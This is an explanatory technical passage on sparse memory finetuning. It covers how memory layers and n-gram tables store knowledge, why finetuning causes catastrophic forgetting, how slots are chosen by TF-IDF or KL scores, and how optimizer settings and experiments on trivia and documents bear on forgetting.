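# Updating selected memory slots in language models to add, correct and delete knowledge

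## What is a memory slot, and why does further training make a model forget?

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) introduced sparse memory finetuning, which teaches a language model new material by changing a small, chosen part of its parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and its parameters store what it learns from text. Developers normally freeze the parameters when they release the model. After that, some facts go out of date and others turn out to have been wrong from the start. The model may also have learned a few things it shouldn't have. To fix these problems in the model itself without training a new one, a developer has to change its parameters.

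Knowledge editing means changing what a model outputs about one fact while leaving other facts alone. Unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Both are difficult in an ordinary model, which spreads its knowledge over many shared parameters. Some newer models keep part of their knowledge in a large table of separate slots, and sparse memory finetuning updates selected slots in that table.

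### From the feedforward layer to the memory layer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks with two main parts each. An attention layer moves information between tokens. A feedforward layer then processes each token's vector (the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network) separately from the others. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, put about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters in its feedforward layers, and write such a layer as

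$$FF(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $K$ and $V$ are tables of parameters, and $f$ is a simple function such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. They treat each row of $K$ as a key and the matching row of $V$ as its value. On that reading the layer compares $x$ with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well.

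To test the idea, they drew 160 keys at random from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text passages that best matched each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key in the first layer responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer to passages about television series. So the entries have recognisable content, but a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 entries in a layer. The layer's output was a blend of hundreds of values, and in roughly two thirds of cases or more, its top predicted word differed from the top word of every single entry. This makes it hard to say that any one value holds a fact.

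A memory layer also has keys and values, but it has far more of them than a feedforward layer and uses far fewer at a time. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced the feedforward layer in up to three blocks with a lookup into millions of key-value pairs. A memory slot is one trained key and its value. Attention layers have keys and values too, but they compute them from each new text, whereas those in a memory layer are parameters that persist from one text to the next.

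The design helps on factual questions. With 64 million slots, a model of 1.3 billion base parameters approached the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ten times as much computation. However, Berges and colleagues found that performance got worse with more than three memory layers, so a model of this kind keeps most of its ordinary feedforward layers. The design also doesn't ensure that a given fact is stored only in the slots and not elsewhere in the network.

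### One lookup, step by step

For an input vector $x$, Lin and colleagues write the lookup in four lines:

$$I = \text{TopK}(K\,q(x),\, k)$$

$$s = \text{softmax}(K_I\, q(x))$$

$$y = s\,V_I$$

$$\text{output} = (y \odot \text{silu}(x^{\top}W_1))^{\top}W_2$$

The layer multiplies $x$ by a trained matrix to get a query $q(x)$. It scores every key by its inner product with the query (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) and keeps the $k$ slots with the highest scores; $I$ is the list of those slots. The softmax turns the $k$ scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer uses them to compute $y$, the weighted sum of the chosen slots' values. The layer then computes a second vector from $x$, using $\text{silu}(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$, and multiplies $y$ by it entry by entry. This vector acts as a gate, letting the current input strengthen or damp each part of the lookup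 result. Finally, the matrix $W_2$ brings the result back to the width of the network.

A toy memory with six slots and $k = 2$ shows the arithmetic. The last two columns give the scores for two different queries.

| Slot | Key | Value | Score for query (2, 1) | Score for query (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | 3 | 4 |
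| 4 | (−1, 0) | (2, 5) | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | (0, −1) | (3, 1) | −1 | −3 |
| 6 | (−1, −1) | (1, 3) | −3 | −4 |

For the query (2, 1), the two best slots are slot 3, with a score of 3, and slot 1, with a score of 2. The other four slots contribute nothing. The softmax turns the two scores into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The weighted sum is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2), or about (2.92, 0.54). If the gate vector is (1, 0.5), it halves the second entry, giving (2.92, 0.27).

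Scoring every key would be very slow with a million slots. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) therefore builds each key from two halves, so that two lists of 1,024 half-keys give about a million keys. The layer finds the $k$ best halves in each list and searches only the $k \times k$ pairs they form. These pairs always include the $k$ best keys overall, and finding them this way takes roughly a thousandth of the computation of a full search.

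Memory layers usually run several lookups in parallel, called heads, which have their own queries and keys but share the same values. The main model of Lin and colleagues has a million slots, four heads and $k = 32$, so each token uses at most 128 slots, or about 0.01 per cent of the total.

### Rows found by hashing

A second way to pick a row from a large table needs no trained keys. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called Engram, which uses n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. Engram first merges tokens that differ only in such things as capital letters. At each position, it then takes the last two tokens, the last three and so on up to a set length. It converts each n-gram into row numbers with several fixed formulas, called hash functions, and joins the rows it finds there into one vector $e$. This report uses the term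 n-gram memory table for any such structure.

Possible n-grams vastly outnumber the rows, so unrelated phrases sometimes land on the same one. Using several hash functions helps, because two phrases that collide under one will seldom collide under all of them. Engram also has a gate, though a different one from the memory layer's:

$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{RMSNorm}(h)^{\top}\,\text{RMSNorm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

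Here $h$ is the token's current vector, which already carries information from the earlier text, $d$ is the number of entries in $h$, RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The layer multiplies the retrieved content by $\alpha$, which acts as a gate. The gate opens when the content fits the context; otherwise $\alpha$ falls towards zero and the rows add almost nothing. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) notes that Engram's gates open for local patterns such as multi-token names and fixed phrases.

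The two kinds of table differ in what determines the address. A memory layer computes its query after attention has mixed in the context, so the word "Mercury" can lead to different slots in passages about planets and thermometers. Two sentences about the same subject can also share slots even if their wording differs. An n-gram table always fetches the same rows for "the planet Mercury", and other rows for "the planet closest to the Sun". Context affects only how much of the content retrieved from those rows gets through. Anyone with the hash functions can easily work out the row numbers for an exact phrase, but a fact can appear in many phrases.

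Companies have already released large models with n-gram tables. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model has 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes hashed lookup with a contextual gate in another model family. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured what such tables contribute by making every lookup return zero. The DeepSeek model's score on PopQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 44.2 to 20.9, while its score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, fell only from 96.4 to 95.8. In this model, the table seems to matter much more for facts than for reasoning. A table can also carry a good deal besides facts, depending on the model: LongCat-Flash-Lite, a third model with such a table, fell from 90.8 to 13.0 on GSM8K.

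### Why further training makes a model forget

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) give the standard explanation, which is that training on a new task changes weights that matter for the old one. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed way, then in a second way, then in a third. With ordinary training, performance on the first shuffle fell once training on the second began, and it kept falling. Training on all the tasks together avoids this, because each adjustment to the weights then has to suit all of them.

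Language models have the same weakness because, according to *CRAFT* (2026), each new task updates the parameters that encode prior knowledge. To count the parameters responsible, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared, for each parameter, the adjustment that would improve the model's performance on new data with the one that would improve its performance on what it already knew. The two adjustments were in opposite directions for 50 to 75 per cent of parameters, and the harm from these parameters generally outweighed the benefit from the others.

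Shared parameters probably don't explain all of the forgetting, though. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained several models on Korean text while freezing one group of parameters at a time, to see which group's changes caused the forgetting. Much of it came from the output embeddings, the vectors that the model uses to score each possible next token. Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest recent gradients (the values used to adjust parameters during training) prevented 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting in five of the six settings, without impairing learning. Every training step slightly lowers the scores of tokens that are not the right answer. The researchers propose that this causes forgetting because tokens that hardly occur in Korean text receive almost only these small downward adjustments, which Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, scales up into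 full-sized steps.

When the new data was English instructions instead, freezing the feedforward layers prevented 28 to 45 per cent of the forgetting, and the output embeddings mattered much less. So the shared-parameter explanation seems to fit best when new text resembles the old, as English trivia does. Sparse memory finetuning freezes everything outside the chosen slots, so it automatically avoids damage to the output embeddings. Part of its advantage over training the whole model may come from this rather than from which slots it picks.

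Developers have several ways of training a model further, and most of the familiar ones guard against forgetting to some degree:

- Full finetuning may change every parameter of the model, and so offers no protection of its own.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices that add a correction to them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article on the subject, compares this to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but would never turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.
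- Replay mixes old data in with the new, so that training has to serve both. It works well, but the developer needs access to the old data, and the amount to rehearse grows with every round.
- A penalty on changing important weights lets unimportant ones move freely and holds the others near their old values.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues call their version of the penalty elastic weight consolidation. It minimises

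$$E_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where $E_{\text{new}}(w)$ is the error on the new task when the weights are $w$, $w_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one.

### Few slots per token, many per batch

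A memory layer may allow a more direct remedy. When the toy memory trains on the query (2, 1), the error signal reaches the values of only two slots, 3 and 1. If training changes only values and leaves the keys and the rest of the network fixed, every text still reads the same slots as before. From here on, "updating a slot" means changing only its value. A query of (−2, −1) reads slots 6 and 4, so this training leaves its output unchanged. Lample and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that each input updates only a handful of slots, although they valued this for its efficiency.

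The query (1, 3), however, can be affected, because it reads slots 3 and 2. If training on the first text moves the value of slot 3 from (4, 0) to (0, 4), the weighted sum for this second query goes from about (3.19, 0.27) to (0.27, 3.19), even if the two texts are unrelated. In a real model, a slot like slot 3 may help with sentence structure or a broad subject area. Lin and colleagues found that training every slot the new text reads still causes forgetting, and they suspect that general-purpose slots like this are the cause.

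Although each token reads few slots, a training batch can read a sizeable part of the table. At 128 reads per token, a batch of 64 sequences with 64 tokens each makes over half a million reads, though many are of the same slots. Some slots are also used much more than others. In one memory of about a million slots, Lample and colleagues found that test articles used only 26 per cent of them. A change to the query network raised this to 80 per cent, but some slots still received far more weight than others. Cheng and colleagues expect n-gram tables to be used unevenly too, since a small fraction of phrases makes up most of ordinary language. A slot used for nearly every text is effectively a shared parameter, which is why Lin and colleagues update only the slots that are used much more for new text than for ordinary text.

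## How does sparse memory finetuning choose the slots it changes?

Sparse memory finetuning chooses slots with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula from document search. TF-IDF gives a word a high score when it is common in one document and rare in the rest of the collection. The word "the" scores low for a page about Vesuvius because it occurs in every other page too, so it is a poor guide to the subject. Lin and colleagues apply the formula to slots instead of words and training batches instead of documents. A slot scores highly when the model reads it often while processing the new batch but reads it in few batches of ordinary text.

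### From counting reads to a ranking

The developer carries out the first step below once, in advance, and repeats the others for every batch of new text:

1. Run 1,000 random batches of ordinary text through the model and note, for each slot, how many of those batches read it at least once. Lin and colleagues use DCLM, a large collection of web text for pretraining, as this background corpus.
2. Find the slots that each token of the new batch reads, and count the reads of each slot.
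3. Score every slot by TF-IDF.
4. Mark the $t$ slots with the highest scores as trainable.
5. Compute the model's predictions as usual, with all the slots that the tokens read.
6. Compute the gradients, and change only the values of the marked slots.

The score of slot $i$ is

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{df(i) + 1}$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch reads slot $i$, the sum runs over all slots, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $df(i)$ is the number of background batches that read slot $i$. The first factor is the slot's share of all reads in the new batch. With 1,000 background batches and natural logarithms, the second factor runs from about 6.9, for a slot that none of them reads, down to zero for a slot that all of them read. A slot of the latter kind scores zero however heavily the new batch uses it.

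The background record is a single number per slot. It doesn't change during training, so a developer can store it with the model instead of keeping the old text, which replay requires. The developer also doesn't have to mark where one task ends and the next begins, because the method ranks the slots again for each batch. However, the method only protects slots that the background corpus uses. If that corpus contains no Portuguese, the record won't reflect which slots help with Portuguese, and training may overwrite them.

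The contents of the new batch also affect which slots are chosen. To teach a single fact, Lin and colleagues fill a batch with 64 paraphrases of it. A slot that the model reads for many of the paraphrases gets a high count, while a slot it reads only because of odd wording in one paraphrase does not. Each paraphrase gets its own sequence so that the model can't predict one by copying another. Because the paraphrases are short, filler tokens take up much of each sequence. Lin and colleagues leave the filler's reads out of the count, since they could otherwise far outnumber the reads related to the fact.

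### A worked example

Suppose that a new batch makes 100,000 reads, and that three of the slots it uses have the following records.

| Slot | Reads in the new batch | Share of the batch | Background batches that read it | Second factor | TF-IDF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.003 | 990 of 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.00003 |
| B | 60 | 0.0006 | 4 of 1,000 | 5.30 | 0.0032 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.02 | 990 of 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

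For slot B, the second factor is the logarithm of 1,001/5, or about 5.30, so the product is 0.0006 × 5.30, or about 0.0032. Slot B ranks first by a wide margin, although the batch reads A five times as often and C more than thirty times as often. If $t$ were 1, training would change only the value of B.

The second factor changes most sharply among slots that few background batches read. A slot read in 100 background batches has a factor of about 2.3, which is less than half of B's but more than 200 times the factor for a slot read in 990. So the formula mostly screens out slots that nearly every batch reads, and the ranking of the rest depends heavily on their counts in the new batch.

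The size of the background batches also affects a slot's score, though less obviously. Suppose one ordinary sequence in twenty reads a slot, and sequences are independent. If each background batch holds one sequence, about 5 per cent of the batches will read the slot, and its second factor will be about 3.0. If each batch holds 64 sequences, about 96 per cent of them will read it, and the factor falls to about 0.04. The slot's score is then almost eighty times lower, even though the slot is no more general.

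### Comparing shares of reads instead

Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, proposed another way to score slots, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another. Let $p_{\text{batch}}(i)$ be slot $i$'s share of the reads in the new batch, and $p_{\text{bg}}(i)$ its share in the background. The divergence is a sum with one term per slot, and the KL rule uses each slot's own term as its score:

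$$s_{\text{KL}}(i) = p_{\text{batch}}(i) \cdot \log \frac{p_{\text{batch}}(i) + \varepsilon}{p_{\text{bg}}(i) + \varepsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A slot scores zero if it receives the same share of reads in the new batch as in ordinary text, and below zero if it receives a smaller share in the new batch.

Suppose that the three slots in the example account for 0.0028, 0.000002 and 0.0001 of all background reads. The scores change as follows.

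| Slot | Share of the new batch | Share of background reads | Ratio | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.0028 | 1.07 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.0006 | 0.000002 | 300 | 0.0034 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.106 |

C now ranks first by a wide margin. If the background batches are as large as the new one, each reads C about ten times on average and A about 280 times. TF-IDF counts one read in a background batch the same as 280, so it rates C as just as general as A. The KL rule uses the number of reads, so it scores C highly because C's share of reads in the new batch is 200 times its normal level. A slot like C might serve a broad subject such as medicine, which ordinary text mentions often but briefly.

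It isn't obvious whether a developer should prefer B or C. C handles 2 per cent of the new batch's reads, so changing it could teach the model the new text quickly. But C also has fifty times B's share of ordinary reads, so any damage would be more widespread. The choice of rule matters less when $t$ is larger. With $t = 2$, both rules would pick B and C. In tests, neither rule has done better on every measure.

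These KL scores depend on counting background reads one by one, as Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, did in May 2026. If $b(i)$ is the total number of background reads of slot $i$, their background share is

$$p_{\text{bg}}(i) = \frac{b(i) + 1}{\sum_j (b(j) + 1)}$$

The April paper by Goyal and colleagues, the same four researchers, uses $df(i)$ in place of $b(i)$. It therefore compares a slot's share of reads in the new batch with its share of batch counts in the background, which is a different kind of quantity. A slot's count rises by only one for each background batch in which it is read, however many reads it gets, so heavily used slots end up with background shares that are far too small.

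In the example, A and C would have the same background share, because 990 batches read each of them. If the counts across the whole table add up to 50 million, the scores are about 0.015 for A, 0.005 for B and 0.138 for C. A therefore ranks above B, even though the new batch uses A hardly more than ordinary text does. A outranks B whenever the total exceeds about 830,000, which is always the case with a million slots, because adding 1 to each slot's count contributes a million by itself. The two papers' results for "the KL rule" therefore come from different rules, and only the May version reliably screens out a slot like A.

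### How many slots to train

The developer chooses the number $t$ by trial. Lin and colleagues found that 500 was enough for learning single facts. They used 10,000 for documents, where each batch contains 64 rewritings of one paragraph-sized chunk, because they reasoned that such a batch carries more information. A document batch also requires eight times as many memory reads, because its sequences have 512 tokens instead of 64.

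In a memory of a million slots, 500 is 0.05 per cent and 10,000 is 1 per cent. Each value in their model is a list of 1,024 numbers, so training changes about half a million numbers per step for a fact and about ten million for a chunk. A higher $t$ provides more slots for the new material, but the added slots rank lower and other text is more likely to use them. If $t$ covers every slot the batch reads, the ranking has no effect. Lin and colleagues suggest a future version could adapt $t$ to each input.

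These figures describe a single step, and the selection changes from one batch to the next. With one step per fact, a run over 1,000 facts could change as many as 500,000 slots, or half the table, if the selections never overlapped. Gupta and colleagues distinguish what one step changes from what a whole run can change. Their model has three memory layers of 16,384 slots each. With $t$ at 512 per layer, a step changes about 1.4 million numbers, but the whole run may change any of about 44 million.

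### Blocking the gradient

Once the $t$ slots are known, the developer has to keep training away from all the others without removing them from the calculation. Lin and colleagues do this in one line of code:

```
mem = mem * trainable_mask + mem.detach() - (mem * trainable_mask).detach()
```

Here `mem` is the table of values, and `trainable_mask` holds a 1 for each chosen slot and a 0 for every other. The function `detach()` returns the same numbers but treats them as constants, so no gradient passes through them. For a chosen slot with value $v$, the line gives $v + v - v$, which is $v$. For any other slot it gives $0 + v - 0$, which is also $v$, so the model's predictions are unchanged. Gradients pass only through the first term, which the mask multiplies by 1 for chosen slots and by 0 for the rest, so only the chosen slots receive a gradient.

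Goyal and colleagues get the same gradients differently. They compute gradients for every slot the batch reads, then set the gradient rows of the unselected slots to zero before the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates) runs.

In the toy memory from the previous section, training on the query (2, 1) changed slot 3, which also changed the output for an unrelated query, (1, 3). Suppose the ranking now picks slot 1, the other slot that (2, 1) reads, and leaves out slot 3. Slot 3 still supplies most of the output for (2, 1), but training no longer changes its value, and the output for (1, 3) stays the same.

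The model learns more slowly as a result. The gradient for a slot's value is the error signal at the layer's output multiplied by the slot's weight, which is about 0.73 for slot 3 and 0.27 for slot 1. If both slots trained at the same learning rate (the number that scales each step), they would move the output for (2, 1) by $0.73^2 + 0.27^2$, or about 0.61, times the error signal. Slot 1 alone moves it by $0.27^2$, or about 0.07, times the error signal, roughly an eighth as far. This probably helps explain why Lin and colleagues use learning rates as high as 2 and 5 for their fact experiments, while the rates they tried for full finetuning with AdamW, the standard optimizer, are well below 0.001.

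### Why the keys stay fixed

Training could change the keys too, but then the background record would go out of date, because it lists the slots that ordinary text reads with the old keys. Suppose training moved the key of slot 4 in the toy memory from (−1, 0) to (2, 2). For the query (1, 3), slot 4 would then score 8, above slot 3's score of 4, and the query would read slot 4 instead of slot 2. The output for that query would change even if every value in the table stayed the same.

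Only in a model with a single memory layer do fixed keys guarantee that a given text still uses the same slots after finetuning. The main model of Lin and colleagues has one memory layer, in the twelfth of its 22 blocks. The model of Gupta and colleagues has three, in the sixth, twelfth and eighteenth blocks. Changing a value in the sixth block alters the vectors that reach the other two, so the model may read different slots there for the same text, even though the keys have not changed.

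Fixed keys also limit what the model can learn. Training the values alone can improve the answer to a question only if the model already reads at least one of the same trainable slots for that question as for the training paraphrases.

### A zero gradient does not always freeze a slot

Lin and colleagues first trained every method with the AdamW optimizer. Sparse memory finetuning forgot less than full finetuning and LoRA, and it forgot even less when they switched it to SGD (stochastic gradient descent), a simpler optimizer. SGD did not help the other two methods in the same way. Full finetuning with SGD scored 0.65 on the new facts, but its score on a separate set of factual questions fell to 0.01, from about 0.14 in runs with learning rates too low to have any effect. So SGD alone can't explain why sparse memory finetuning forgets so little.

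Why would the optimizer matter so much here? Lin and colleagues mention three features of AdamW that may interact badly with sparse updates: momentum, step sizes that adapt to each parameter, and weight decay. They don't test them separately, so how much each contributes is a matter of inference from the formulas. SGD changes a parameter $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. If $g$ is zero, $\theta$ stays put. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, and apart from a correction that matters mainly in the early steps, it works as follows:

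$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1) g, \qquad u \leftarrow \beta_2 u + (1 - \beta_2) g^2$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \frac{m}{\sqrt{u} + \epsilon} - \eta \lambda \theta$$

The average $m$ is the momentum. Suppose that $\beta_1$ is 0.9, a common setting, and that one batch selects a slot but later batches don't. The slot's gradient adds a tenth of its size to $m$, which then shrinks by a tenth at every step. If $u$ hardly changes in the meantime, about nine tenths of the slot's total movement happens after the step that selected it, while the model is training on other facts. *ANCORA* (2026), a paper on training models to reason through self-play, derives the same effect for AdamW and estimates that it lasts about ten steps. The delayed movement may do little harm, because the slot did rank highly, but if it goes too far, no new gradient from the original fact will correct it.

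The average $u$ sets the adaptive step size. If a slot has had no gradient for a long time, the next gradient moves it by about three times the learning rate at the common settings ($\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$), almost regardless of the gradient's size. A slot that contributes very little to the new fact would barely move under SGD, but here it can move as far as one that contributes a great deal.

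The last term, $\eta\lambda\theta$, is weight decay, which pulls each parameter slightly towards zero at every step. It may be the most serious of the three, because it also acts on the general-purpose slots that the ranking is supposed to protect. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, met this problem when adding Indian-language tokens to an existing model. They meant to train only the new tokens' vectors and gave the old tokens' vectors a gradient of zero, but weight decay still moved the old vectors by about 4 per cent over 8,000 steps. During this training, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings to a passage, fell from 71.5 per cent to 34 per cent, not far above chance.

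They kept the old vectors unchanged by saving them before each step and restoring them afterwards. The score recovered only to 50 per cent when the training text was all in Indian languages, but returned to 79 per cent, its level before they added any tokens, when 10 per cent of the text was English. So weight decay was probably not the only cause of the collapse. Almost every text depends on token vectors, so a memory with a million slots may be less sensitive to a drift of this size.

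A developer can easily miss the problem, because software libraries differ in how they handle a gradient of zero. According to the documentation of the PyTorch library, its optimizers skip a parameter that has no gradient but still take a step if the gradient is zero. A memory layer's values form one large table, so masking produces a table of gradients with many zero rows, and AdamW takes a step on those rows too. Keras, another library, has a version of Adam that applies momentum even to rows that the current batch did not use, according to its documentation. PyTorch also offers SparseAdam, which updates only the entries whose gradients are not zero.

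Without weight decay, Adam doesn't change a memory row that has never received a gradient. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) relies on this in a model with an n-gram memory table, where rows for n-grams absent from the training text have no gradient or stored momentum and so stay exactly as they were. But if sparse memory finetuning trains a slot in one batch and masks it in the next, Adam can still change the slot using momentum left over from the first batch.

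Goyal and colleagues write that setting the gradients to zero leaves the other slots unchanged. That is true for plain SGD, but AdamW requires extra precautions because its weight decay can shrink a slot even when the gradient is zero. Gupta and colleagues used AdamW and don't report their weight decay. Their settings imply about 11,250 steps, with a learning rate that starts at 0.0005 and declines. At a weight decay of 0.1, the value Lin and colleagues used for full finetuning and LoRA, a slot that was never selected would lose about a quarter of its size over the run. At 0.01 it would lose about 3 per cent. In Gupta and colleagues' better-performing design, the memory layer adds its output to that of the original feedforward layer. Shrinking the unselected values would therefore move the model back towards the one they started from, which could lower the measured forgetting for a reason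 unrelated to which slots the rule picked.

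## How much less did the first tested model forget?

Lin and colleagues taught a language model 1,000 facts and then checked how well it still answered other questions. Its score on these fell by 11 per cent with sparse memory finetuning, 71 per cent with LoRA and 89 per cent with full finetuning. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

Lin and colleagues ran sparse memory finetuning on the million-slot model described earlier. It has 1.3 billion base parameters plus 1 billion in the memory, according to a 2025 blog post by first author Jessy Lin, *continual learning problem*. For LoRA and full finetuning, the researchers used a dense model, which has ordinary feedforward layers throughout.

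### A thousand trivia facts

The facts came from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. Lin and colleagues turned 1,000 of the questions into statements and taught the model one statement per batch, in paraphrased form. For a question about the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, one paraphrase is "A cat named Vienna appeared in the TV series Rising Damp." Some paraphrases omit part of the fact. For a question about the first US-born winner of golf's British Open, one paraphrase states only that Walter Hagen's win was a historic moment for US golfers.

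To measure learning, they asked the model the original questions and scored its answers by F1, which compares the words in an answer with those in the reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the fraction of the words in the model's answer that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Walter Hagen" and the model answers "golfer Walter Hagen", $P$ is 2/3, $R$ is 1 and the F1 score is 0.8.

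They measured forgetting on two tasks held out of training. The first, NaturalQuestions, consists of questions that people typed into Google and is also scored by F1. The second is GSM8K, the set of mathematics problems, for which they report the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct solutions. NLL is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability, and it is still useful when a model is too small to solve many problems. Berges and colleagues chose it for some of their own tests because the accuracy of small models can be low and noisy.

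The 89, 71 and 11 per cent are relative drops in the NaturalQuestions score. The dense model started at only about 0.14 and fell to about 0.015 with full finetuning and about 0.04 with LoRA. An 11 per cent drop from the same starting point would be a loss of about 0.015. On a scale of 0 to 100, sparse memory finetuning lost one or two points, while the other methods lost ten to twelve. The model didn't know many of the answers to begin with, and after full finetuning it could give almost none of them.

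Many of the facts it learned were not really new either. Before any finetuning, the dense model already scored 0.36 on the 1,000 TriviaQA questions, presumably because its pretraining text contained a lot of trivia. So the experiment partly measures how well each method strengthens facts that the model half knew. That may be easier to do without damage than adding unfamiliar facts, because pretraining may already have given familiar facts some slots of their own. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing their facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold. Before training on these facts, their model got only 4 per cent of the questions right, even under lenient grading.

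### Learning from documents

In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained on documents instead of single statements. They took 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and collected the Wikipedia documents that contain the answers, 1,824 chunks in total. With the batch sizes given earlier, one pass over these chunks is up to 60 million tokens, including filler, compared with about 4 million for the trivia facts.

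This is closer to how a developer might want to use the method, since new information usually arrives in documents and nobody has picked out the important sentences. It is also harder, because there are about 18 chunks for every question. The model has to store a lot of untested material and still remember the few tested facts after training on everything else.

Sparse memory finetuning again learned the new material and forgot substantially less than LoRA and full finetuning. The result is useful mainly because it shows that the advantage doesn't depend on each batch containing a single fact. But 100 questions are too few to rank the methods closely on how much they learned, since the sampling error on a score near 50 per cent would be about 10 points in either direction.

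### The trade-off between learning and forgetting

Any method can forget less by learning less. With a low enough learning rate, the model hardly changes, so it keeps its old knowledge but gains nothing new. A single pair of learning and forgetting scores for each method could therefore mislead, because one method might have been run with settings that change the model less.

Lin and colleagues dealt with this by running each method many times. For full finetuning they varied the learning rate. For LoRA they also varied the rank (the size of the added matrices), a scaling factor, and whether to adapt all the layers or only attention. For sparse memory finetuning they varied the learning rate and $t$, the number of slots that each step may change. According to *continual learning problem*, they then plotted each run as a point, with its score on the new facts on one axis and its NaturalQuestions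 score on the other.

One run is clearly better than another if it does at least as well on both axes and strictly better on one. If neither run is clearly better, the choice depends on how much the developer values new knowledge over old. A method's trade-off curve consists of the runs that no other run of that method beats. One method has a better curve than another if it can match any amount of learning the other achieves while forgetting less. Sparse memory finetuning had a better curve than both LoRA and full finetuning. With most methods, settings that increased learning also increased forgetting, until training became so aggressive that the score on the new facts fell too.

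An appendix to the paper reports a smaller sweep in which LoRA and full finetuning use SGD, the simpler optimizer that worked best for sparse memory finetuning. The sweep illustrates a trade-off well, but its runs are not the ones behind the 89 and 71 per cent figures. The first row represents all the runs with learning rates too low to have any effect, so it gives the dense model's starting scores.

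| Method | Learning rate | TriviaQA F1 | NaturalQuestions F1 | GSM8K NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either method | 0.0002 or lower | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| Full finetuning | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Full finetuning | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Full finetuning | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| Full finetuning | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
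| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 10 |

The best LoRA run scored 0.58 on TriviaQA and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, beating full finetuning at a rate of 0.02 on both (0.56 and 0.05). Full finetuning at 0.2 learned more than the LoRA run (0.65 on TriviaQA) but kept almost nothing (0.01 on NaturalQuestions), so neither was better on both tasks. The ranking can also change with the held-out task. On GSM8K, full finetuning at 0.02 did slightly better than the best LoRA run, with an NLL of 2.0 against 2.2.

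With the same optimizer, sparse memory finetuning scored above 0.7 on TriviaQA and had an NLL below 1.5 on GSM8K, beating every run in the table on both. Its NaturalQuestions score is harder to compare because the appendix gives it only as below 0.15. If the model started no lower than the dense one and lost 11 per cent, it would have finished at about 0.125 or higher, above every run in the table that learned anything.

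### Which parts of the method matter

Lin and colleagues ran ablations that relaxed the method's restrictions on training. An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see what that part contributes.

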